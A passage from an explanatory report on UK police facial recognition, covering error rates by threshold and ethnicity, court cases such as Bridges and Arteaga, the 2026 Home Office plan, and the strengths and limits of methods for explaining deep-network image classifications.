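Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 misses less than one additional wanted person and avoids flagging about 33 innocent people. Even at 55, more than a third of the alerts are wrong, although the software wrongly flags only one innocent face in 5,700.

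The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, as well as on the software. If 100 of the 28,500 were on the watchlist, the same software at 55 would produce 89 true alerts and five false ones, making 95% of alerts correct. With only one such person in the crowd, the figure would be 15%. A court that heard only "one in 5,700" might mistake it for the chance that the police had stopped the wrong man.

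London's results are much better than the example. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) lists every deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), with its watchlist size, threshold, alerts and outcomes. Between January and 7 September, cameras scanned about four million faces and raised about 2,400 alerts, of which the force confirmed 13 as false. That is about one error per 300,000 faces, or one per 190 alerts. The Met usually quotes the rate per face, but the rate per alert is more useful to someone officers have just stopped. In the Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner spoke of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year.

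The Met used NEC's software at a threshold of 0.64, with watchlists of about 17,000 to 19,000 images. It mostly sent the cameras to crime hotspots, where wanted people may be more common. The force itself decides which alerts were false, and it recorded about 40 others as true but unconfirmed. Even if all of those were wrong, about 98% of alerts would have been right.

Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in London at a cost of £320,000. They got one false match, and no arrests resulted directly from the technology. The rail police's software could still have been as accurate as the Met's if very few wanted people walked past.

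### Error rates by ethnicity

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had earlier tested NEC's software for the Met and South Wales Police. Computer Weekly reported that, at a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000 images, the software would wrongly flag one person in 6,000, and that the results were "equitable" across gender and ethnicity. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches rose and affected Black people significantly more often.

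The two later tests show the same pattern. The laboratory tested Corsight's software for live use and the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds records from forces across the UK. Both tests used about 180,000 reference images. For Corsight, the false positive column gives the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that produced an alert. For Cognitec, it gives the share of searches that returned a candidate although the person was not in the database.

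| Software and threshold | Correct matches found | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight, 45 | 93.8% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| Corsight, 50 | 91.7% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% |
| Corsight, 55 | 89.3% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |
| Corsight, 60 | 86.7% | 0% | 0.18% | 0% |
| Cognitec, 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
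| Cognitec, 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cognitec, 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real watchlists are usually smaller, and with 18,000 images the Corsight false positive rates should be about a tenth of these.

The laboratory called the Corsight software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences were not statistically significant. But at that threshold there were only seven false alerts, from three people, two of them Black and one Asian. The laboratory acknowledged that a sample that small could not have revealed a moderate difference, so the result does not prove that Black and white passers-by face the same risk.

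At a threshold of 50, the laboratory's judgement of whether the software is equitable depends on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 images, the software is expected to wrongly flag about one Black woman in 375, which is worse than the police guideline of one in 1,000, so the laboratory called it inequitable. With 1,800 images, the rate falls to about one in 3,700 and the laboratory called it equitable, though Black women were still the group most often wrongly flagged.

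Essex Police paused its deployments when a University of Cambridge study found that the Corsight software was better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than anyone else. The National Physical Laboratory found a similar gap in recognition rates at a match threshold of 55 (94% for Black men, 86% for white men), but it was not statistically significant. The force then adopted that threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found the software disproportionately misidentifies people. That is a fair summary for 55, but the laboratory found significant differences in false alerts at 50 and below.

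The Cognitec results are more worrying. The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, says in its *Summary* (2025) that forces search about 19 million custody photographs some 25,000 times a month. It says that at the match threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database, and is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The *Summary* does not give the threshold. In the laboratory's table, a rate over 99% corresponds to thresholds below about 0.8. At those thresholds, at least 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database still produced a candidate. At 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

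In a retrospective search, the people at risk are those whose custody photographs resemble the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate, at a threshold of 0.7, if suspects had the same mix of gender and ethnicity as people arrested. Black women made up 1% of arrests but would be 9% of the top wrong candidates, and Asian men made up 7% of arrests but would be 27%. The test photographs were large and mostly clear, unlike much CCTV footage, so error rates in real cases could be quite different.

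Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a stricter, more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The software dated from 2020, and Cognitec had released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

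### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The laboratory did not include checks by officers in its tests, so these error rates do not reflect them. Police and ministers rely heavily on those checks, but there is little published evidence of how often officers reject an alert.

The best-known study is small and dates from 2019. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex analysed the 42 usable alerts from six of the Met's trial deployments. Officers rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and found that 14 of the 22 they stopped were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers acted on nearly half of the false alerts (14 of 30), not counting the four people they lost. The software has improved a lot since then, but that does not make officers better at recognising its remaining errors.

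More recent figures are too limited to settle the matter. The Met had ten false alerts in a year, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and officers did not stop four of the people flagged. Eight of the ten were Black, which the force attributed to the very small sample. In the 2026 deployment list, nearly 900 of the 2,400 alerts ended in no action. The list does not show whether officers disbelieved the alert, lost sight of the person, or spoke to them and found nothing to arrest them for, but an extra column could record this.

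In a retrospective search, a trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer checks them again, and officers are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The weakness of comparing faces at this stage is that software has already picked the most similar ones out of 19 million. If the suspect isn't in the database, the best candidate is a stranger who looks like him, so an officer who sees a strong resemblance learns little beyond what the score already showed. In August 2026, the ICO reported that the five forces it audited followed the rules less well for retrospective searches than for live ones (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

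### Bridges: secrecy does not excuse a force from checking

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition cameras, which he said had scanned him once in a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three grounds in August 2020. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Its data protection impact assessment was deficient. It had also not met the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes.

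On the third ground, the court found that the force had never tried to find out, either itself or through an independent expert, whether the software was biased. The supplier said it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces but would not disclose the details because they were commercially confidential. The judges thought that understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty to a company.

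The force also relied on its officers, who checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as an answer, partly because people also make mistakes when they compare faces. The force's own analysis of its alerts could not settle the question either, because the force had deleted the data of everyone the software had not flagged and so did not know the make-up of the crowd.

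Nobody proved in Bridges's case that the software was biased, and he did not get an explanation of how it had compared his face with other faces. He won a ruling that police forces must check the software for bias before and during use. Essex Police cite relevant case law among their reasons for commissioning tests, and the published error rates are probably the ruling's most useful result for defence lawyers.

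### Arteaga: what the defence may obtain

In 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre ran a facial recognition search on the shop's footage and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police, where an analyst took a still from it, ran another search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses picked him out of sets of photographs, and prosecutors charged him.

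In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the defendant's lawyers asked for the name of the facial recognition software, its source code and error rates, the facial measurements it used and the weight it gave to each, the original picture and any edited versions, the full list of candidates, details of the database and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed that decision because the defence needed the material to test whether the technology was reliable, and nobody could judge the material's value to the defence without seeing it. As in *Pickett*, the trial judge could use a protective order to guard trade secrets.

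The software had only produced a lead, and the witnesses would supply the identification at trial. The court still treated the defence as entitled to investigate the search, an approach that would help the van owner whom detectives found through the invented image classifier. The decision was sensible because the search affected the later evidence. If software finds a man who looks like the robber and police show a witness his photograph, the witness may well pick him because of the same resemblance.

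The candidate list may be the most useful item. If Arteaga was fourth on it, his lawyers could ask what the detectives did about the three people ranked above him. The edited pictures are also important because brightening a face or filling in a shadow changes the numbers the network produces. The request for measurements and weights is the only one that can't be met for a deep network.

New Jersey rulings do not bind English courts. The Home Office describes facial recognition search results as intelligence, not evidence, so a defendant in England might never hear about a search unless prosecutors decide they must disclose it.

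### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when live facial recognition matched him to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents.

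He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to the High Court. They challenged the force's September 2024 policy rather than the technology itself, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use facial recognition and against whom, in breach of the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), two judges dismissed the claim on 21 April. The policy allowed deployments only at crime hotspots, at places where missing people might be, for protective security, or on specific intelligence about a wanted person. It also set criteria for watchlists and required senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment. The judges found that these rules corrected the faults identified in Bridges.

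The ruling is narrower than the Met's celebration of it might suggest. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The judges refused to admit expert reports about how widely the cameras reached or how well they worked, because those points did not bear on whether the policy was clear enough. Page (2026) concludes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that there would be an appeal.

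Even if Thompson had won, he would not have received reasons for his match. He hardly needed them, since brothers look alike, but he did need the officers to accept his documents.

His case reveals a gap in the tests. The published rates describe a stranger's risk of being misidentified, and the risk to a wanted man's brother must be much higher. The laboratory's 401 volunteers included one pair of identical twins, and in the 2025 test the software never mistook one for the other. But comparing the twins' faces produced scores as high as two pictures of the same person typically get. No threshold could reliably separate such a pair without also rejecting many true matches.

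### Testing as a substitute for explanation

Face matching is easier to test than forecasting. A laboratory can check immediately whether the software has matched two photographs of the same person, whereas a HART forecast took two years to check. If police know how often the software errs at each threshold and for different groups of people, they can choose a threshold, and a judge can decide how much weight to give a match. The laboratory can measure these error rates without knowing why the network gave any two faces a particular score.

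For a live alert this may be enough, provided officers treat the alert as a possible match that they still have to check. They can often do so within a minute or two by looking at the man's driving licence. Knowing that the network had responded to his cheekbones would not help them check the match.

The tests also have limits. All five deployments took place on bright, sunny days, yet the share of wanted people that Corsight's software identified ranged from 84% to 93%. Each test covers one version of the software, so an update can make the results out of date. As with the van classifier, an error rate cannot show whether a particular match is wrong.

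The limits of accuracy testing matter most when resemblance is the main evidence. If a search matches a CCTV still to a custody photograph, the software, the operator and the witness could all be wrong because the suspect looks like the offender, and he may be unable to prove he was elsewhere. Test results can justify investigating him, but only independent evidence, such as phone records or fingerprints, can justify further action. He also needs the decision record, because the quality of the still and the other people the search returned may be his best arguments.

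### The Home Office plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new law on police facial recognition, after a consultation that had closed in February. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the law's four main parts. The table compares them with what somebody like Thompson might want.

| Part of the plan | What it would do | What a misidentified person might gain |
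|---|---|---|
| A specific law | Require police use to be proportionate and led by intelligence | Grounds for challenging the deployment in court |
| An independent watchdog | Advise on standards, scrutinise forces and, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop their use | Possibly somewhere to complain, though the Home Office has not promised this |
| A legal code of practice | Set rules that all forces must follow | A record, if the code requires forces to keep one and release it |
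| Independent testing | Check for bias by age, gender and race | Error rates for people like him, but nothing about his own match |

The plan improves on the current patchwork of rules, particularly for people who would otherwise face repeated false alerts because of a badly chosen threshold. A watchdog that could demand logs from every force could also find patterns that no individual would notice. But the announcement contains no promise to tell people that software misidentified them, to keep a record of each alert, or to give reasons.

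The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its formal response to the consultation, says the law will include obligations on the bodies that use the technology, so there is room to add these duties. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, had asked the government for a single place where affected people could complain and seek redress. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would be in the law and which only in the code, what meaningful oversight would look like, and whether the new body would have enough money. The details will come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.

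A duty to keep records would not be hard to draft. Police in England and Wales must already record a stop and search, and the person can ask for a copy. The code could require the same after a facial recognition stop, with a record of the time, place, software version, threshold, score and outcome. The copy should probably not give everyone the matched picture, because that would reveal that another person is wanted, as it would have with Thompson's brother. The force could keep the picture for the watchdog or a court. Forces would also have to keep the alert long enough for the person to complain, which conflicts with the aim of deleting biometric data quickly. Keeping only the alerts that led to a stop would limit the intrusion to a few thousand people a year in London, out of millions scanned.

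Reasons are harder to provide, because no law can make a police force supply reasons that its software does not produce. The law could realistically require the officer's reasons: why she believed the alert, what she saw when she compared the pictures, and why she carried on after Thompson showed his documents. He could have disputed any of these.

The government's confidence in testing may also be too high. The announcement describes a new retrospective algorithm, available to forces from 2027, as "highly accurate and without bias". A year earlier, the Home Office wrote more cautiously that police could use its new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. Forces will need to use those settings to avoid bias, and some have already lobbied against a stricter setting.

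Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced its own inquiry into technology in policing on 25 November. *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in facial recognition. The committee asks what governance would keep police use proportionate and maintain public confidence, and what safeguards would keep data secure. It does not ask what police should tell people whom the software misidentifies. The committee is accepting evidence until 3 February 2027.

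## Methods for explaining a deep network's classification

A good record can show a wrongly matched man his score, but not the reason for it. Researchers have tried two broad ways to explain the score. One is to apply a second method after the network has run, and the other is to build an interpretable network from the start.

Suppose police seize a man's phone and run its 60,000 pictures through software that looks for child abuse images. A deep network gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the software flags anything at 0.8 or above. It flags 140 pictures. One of them, with a score of 0.9, is a family photograph that the man took of his small daughter at bath time.

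Police and technology companies need software that detects sexually explicit images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) built several such classifiers in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, partly to spare human reviewers from looking at harmful material. They tested the classifiers on pictures from an online service for reporting illegal content. Published tests of explanation methods on classifiers like these are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from classifiers of birds, faces and medical scans.

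An officer will look at the flagged picture, and a jury may too, so nobody needs the network's reasons to decide whether it is illegal. The reasons matter more if police arrest the man before anyone has looked properly, or if looking does not settle a question such as whether a teenager is 17 or 18. The investigator also needs to know how far to trust the other 139 flags.

### Maps of influential pixels

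A pixel map is a copy of the picture, coloured to show which parts most affected the score. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular method, works on a late layer of the network, which holds many coarse grids of numbers calculated from the picture:

1. The program runs the picture through the network and stores the grids.
2. It calculates how sensitive the score is to each grid, which gives each grid a weight.
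3. It multiplies the grids by their weights and adds them together.
4. It stretches the result over the picture as a heat map.

If the map of the bath-time photograph highlights the tiled wall, the network may have learned that illegal pictures often show bathrooms. The investigator then has reason to doubt other flags, and the man has a possible explanation to test. But the map would not show how the network used the tiles. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes two maps of the same dog photograph, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute, and they look almost the same.

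A map can also look convincing when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps from simple gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. An expert who showed a jury such a map could be showing them little more than the outlines in the photograph.

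*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the correct label. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be useful for another, though passing a single check does not prove that its explanations are faithful to the network.

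Newer studies also use a deletion test, which removes the most highlighted parts of the picture first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. A lower score means a faster fall and so a better map. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the highlighted parts first, so a higher score is better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports strong results for Grad-CAM on 200 test pictures of hands. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.081, against 0.211 for removing parts at random, and its insertion score was 0.888, against 0.605. The maps also collapsed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the final part of the network. However, each cell of the map covered 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the fingers.

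Results like these depend on how the researcher removes part of a picture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven mapping methods on a network that classified breast scans, using 116 scans it had not trained on. The table gives deletion scores for the two best methods.

| How they removed a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
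|---|---|---|---|
| Painted it black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Painted it white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Used the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Made the network ignore it | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best maps were hardly better than chance, probably because the patches were unlike anything in the training data and disrupted the network wherever they fell. When the network ignored the patches, the same maps were clearly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues think this last test is the soundest. An expert witness who quotes a deletion score should therefore have to explain how they removed the patches.

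Researchers have no known correct answers against which to check these maps. They can mark where an object is in a picture, but the evidence a network uses may lie elsewhere, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out. If the network responded to the bathroom tiles, a faithful map would highlight the wall and fail any test that rewards highlighting the child.

Maps of the image regions that produced a network's output seem most useful when they direct an investigator to something she can check. *TraffickCam* (2019) describes a search tool for finding the hotel where someone photographed a trafficking victim. The investigator masks the victim and uploads the picture, and the software returns similar hotel rooms. Its developers were adding these maps for each match. If the map highlights a headboard, she can compare the headboards in the two pictures herself.

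### Factor scores

Another approach gives each factor a number for its share of the result. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are factors and the winnings are the network's score. The share of factor i is:

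φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, S is any group of factors that leaves out factor i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The value v(S) is the network's average score when it receives the factors in S and the program fills in the rest with typical values. The formula takes a weighted average of the changes in v from adding factor i to each possible group.

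Suppose the bath-time photograph has two factors, the child and the tiles, and produces these scores:

| What the network receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| The child only | 0.30 |
| The tiles only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With two factors, every weight in the formula is one half.

- The child: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.45
- The tiles: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.35

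The shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions. The shares must account for the full score, a missing factor must get a share of zero, and a factor's share must not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes more.

The man's lawyer could use the 0.35 to argue that a wall accounted for nearly half of the case against him. But the four scores in the table are more useful than the two shares, because they show that neither factor alone would have raised the picture's score anywhere near 0.8. An expert seldom has the full table, because a picture divided into 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶ possible groups of patches. Programs therefore estimate the shares from a sample of groups, and the estimate depends on what they put in place of the missing patches.

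Even an exact calculation can mislead. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) analyse a small model with two factors, each either 0 or 1, and explain the case where both are 1.

| Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When factor 1 is 1, the output is always 1, so factor 2 makes no difference. The average output is 0.75 over all four rows and 1.25 over the two rows where factor 2 is 1. Factor 1 therefore gets ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0, and factor 2 gets ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25. The formula gives all the credit to factor 2, even though factor 1 determined the output. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the averages with a logical test of which factors guarantee the result. That test is easy to apply to four rows but much harder for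 a network with millions of weights.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a broader limit that covers SHAP and similar methods, including Integrated Gradients, which is used to make pixel maps. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who relies on these scores cannot in general do better than guessing whether a change in a factor would raise or lower the result. They found that simply changing the factor and rerunning the model many times can work better. A defence expert could replace the tiles in this photograph and a few hundred others and see how the network's scores change, but she would need a working copy of the network.

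These findings conflict with the claim in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about detecting computer break-ins, that SHAP meets three requirements for explanations in forensic work. The requirements are sensible. Explanations must reflect how the model behaves, come out the same each time, and be understandable to investigators, lawyers and judges. SHAP can meet the second if the examiner keeps its settings fixed, and a list of named factors is fairly easy to read. But a court would probably want to know whether the result would have been different without some factor, and SHAP scores do not reliably show that.

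### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because they earned £30,000 and would have received it if they had earned £45,000. They argue that such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without anyone having to explain the model's internal logic. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested a similar approach for credit scores.

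This is harder with pictures, because the smallest change that flips a network's result may be many tiny alterations that nobody can see. Telling the man that 3,000 pixels should have been slightly bluer would be accurate but would not help him. Researchers therefore use image generators to restrict the changes to realistic ones. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user switch a named concept on or off. The generator then alters the relevant parts of the picture and keeps the rest as it was. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the method flipped the classifier's result at least as often as earlier methods, and its edits stayed closer to the original.

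For the bath-time photograph, such a method might produce an image of the same child against a garden fence, with a score of 0.30. A jury could understand that, and the investigator would learn to distrust flags on bathroom pictures. This image would not prove the flag wrong, because changing the background of an illegal picture might also lower its score. Other edits might also have changed the classification.

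Police would also have to limit the method to edits that lower the score. Raising the score would mean altering an innocent photograph of a child until the software classed it as abuse, which could create an illegal image.

### Networks built to give reasons

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are typical parts of training pictures. A bird might count as a blue jay because its head resembles one blue jay's head and its feathers resemble another's. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, set out the calculation:

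1. A deep network turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. The program measures the distance d between each patch and each prototype.
3. It converts the distance into a similarity, log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)], where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If d² is 0.1 the similarity is about 2.4, and if d² is 4 it is about 0.2.
4. It keeps the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results for each class.

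The explanation always matches the model's calculation, because the model computes its result from the weighted similarities. But the distances in step 2 come from an ordinary deep network, so nobody can say why it places two patches close together. Schlinge and colleagues review earlier research that found these networks perform poorly on compressed images, and messaging apps routinely compress photographs. They also describe users who misjudge the network's result because of confirmation bias.

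Prototypes are also a poor fit for the seized phone case because they would be pieces of the illegal pictures used in training. Police could not simply hand them to the man, and showing them in court would expose the victims again.

An explanation based on named concepts would work better. A concept bottleneck network first scores concepts that people chose, such as "under 18" and "sexual content", and then combines only those scores in a simple final step. The man could accept the first score and dispute the second. His expert could set "sexual content" to zero, repeat the final step and see whether the flag disappeared. Some of the designs that Gutfeter and colleagues tested move in this direction, because they first detect people or body parts in the picture, and an officer can check whether the software found something that is not there.

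The names can be misleading, however. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies two faults. The network may detect a concept inaccurately, or other information may leak into the concept's score. For example, the number labelled "sexual content" might rise whenever there are bathroom tiles, because that helped the network get the right answers in training. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a network can have either fault without the other, so an examiner has to test for both. The design proposed in the first paper greatly reduced leakage and performed as well as ordinary networks on test tasks that combined pictures and text.

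If a defendant says an image was fabricated, the court may need to know why detection software classified it as real or fake. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) proposes that such tools report which signal they found, how they measured it and why it suggests manipulation, instead of relying only on heat maps. A second examiner could then repeat the measurement, for example of the direction of shadows. This is a proposal for future tools, not a test of existing ones.

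### Reading the network's internal features

Researchers also study the numbers inside an existing network to try to find out what it has learned. In one common method, they train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, for example "tiled surface". They can then switch the feature off and see whether the classifier's score changes.

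For the phone classifier, this might reveal that a "tiled surface" feature raises scores across thousands of pictures, which a map of a single photograph could not show. The supplier would benefit most, because it could correct the fault. The man would get a claim about how the network generally behaves and a label that somebody chose by looking at examples, possibly illegal ones.

It is hard to tell whether the labels given to features are right. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tested whether an automatic measure of matching features agreed with human judgement. Participants significantly preferred the features that scored as well matched, but the paper states that this does not prove that every feature has the right meaning. An expert who told a court that "feature 4,112 means nudity" would need evidence that it responds to nudity and to little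 else.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation is of little use to an officer who cannot learn from it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 200 people learned from explanations of varying correctness. Each participant saw wavy curves with a highlighted region and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it. Depending on the group, the highlighted region overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the curve that determined the class.

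The groups predicted correctly 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Even with perfect explanations, many people did little better than chance, and only 14 of the 51 in that group could describe the pattern the AI used. Baer and colleagues chose curves because people can often classify photographs by eye without help from the explanation. The earlier image studies they review found no clear link between how faithful an explanation was and how well people could predict the model. The phone officer can judge the picture for herself, which is an advantage, but it means a good decision by her would not show that the map had helped.

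Seeing the software's answer can also make people worse at spotting its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people working alone with people who saw a model's two most likely answers on 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was too small a gain to rule out chance. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern.

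*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a visual reasoning study in which most of the improvement in accuracy came from the AI's prediction. The additional forms of support did not differ significantly, though showing the AI's estimated probabilities produced the highest accuracy and helped people recover from the most errors.

None of these experiments involved police officers or illegal images, but they suggest that a force should not assume a heat map will make its officers more careful. It would probably do better to follow the ICO's advice to West Yorkshire Police and have officers record their own view before they see the score.

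### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She points out that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a defendant cannot tell whether it is wrong in his.

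An explanation can match a model's results while using different factors. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending might use age and criminal record but not race. Because the three are correlated, a second model built to explain the tool might reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, and suggest that the tool predicts arrest because someone is Black. A judge who believed this would misunderstand how the tool made its prediction.

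Rudin also thinks complexity causes mistakes. COMPAS used more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistyped 1% of them, more than half of all defendants would have at least one error in their file. She says that for records with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complex ones, though people often accept complexity because they believe it improves accuracy. Simple models of this kind exist as alternatives to COMPAS. She thinks this is because limited data usually allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, and a large enough set of them probably contains one that people can understand.

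Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are. Under either version, Durham would have had to compare HART's 509 trees with a short list of rules before using HART on suspects. A police force could easily make that comparison using its old cases.

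Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is weaker against counterfactuals. When an expert replaces the tiles and the score falls to 0.30, that score is the network's actual output rather than an approximation. She instead objects that there may be several counterfactuals, and the organisation cannot know which one would be easiest for a particular person to act on. That matters to somebody who wants a loan, but less to the man with the phone, who wants to show that the flag was a mistake.

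### Images, medicine and tested reliability

Rudin's argument is stronger for forecasting tools than for images. She accepts that deep networks have greatly improved image recognition, but cites prototype networks as evidence that developers can build in interpretability without losing accuracy. Chen and colleagues reported that their prototype network's accuracy was comparable to that of the same network without prototypes. Seven years later, Schlinge and colleagues wrote that opaque models typically do better on images and that matching them remains an unsolved problem.

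The difference in accuracy could matter to victims. Suppose a phone holds 60,000 pictures, 100 of them illegal, and an opaque network finds 97 of those while an interpretable one finds 90. An officer can clear a wrongly flagged bath-time photograph by looking at it, but she will never look at the seven extra illegal pictures that the interpretable network missed. The opaque network seems the better choice for sorting pictures, as long as police take no action against anyone until a person has checked the flagged pictures.

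A more general reply comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Experience and trials had shown that it worked, and patients benefited. On this view, a court should care more about how often the software is wrong on pictures like these than about why it gave a particular score.

But test results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's illness. Such a network can score well in one hospital and fail in another. She concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the problem. Explanation methods may therefore be more useful to the people who test police software than to the suspects it flags, since a tester can run a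 doubtful map or counterfactual on thousands of pictures and check whether the pattern it suggests holds.

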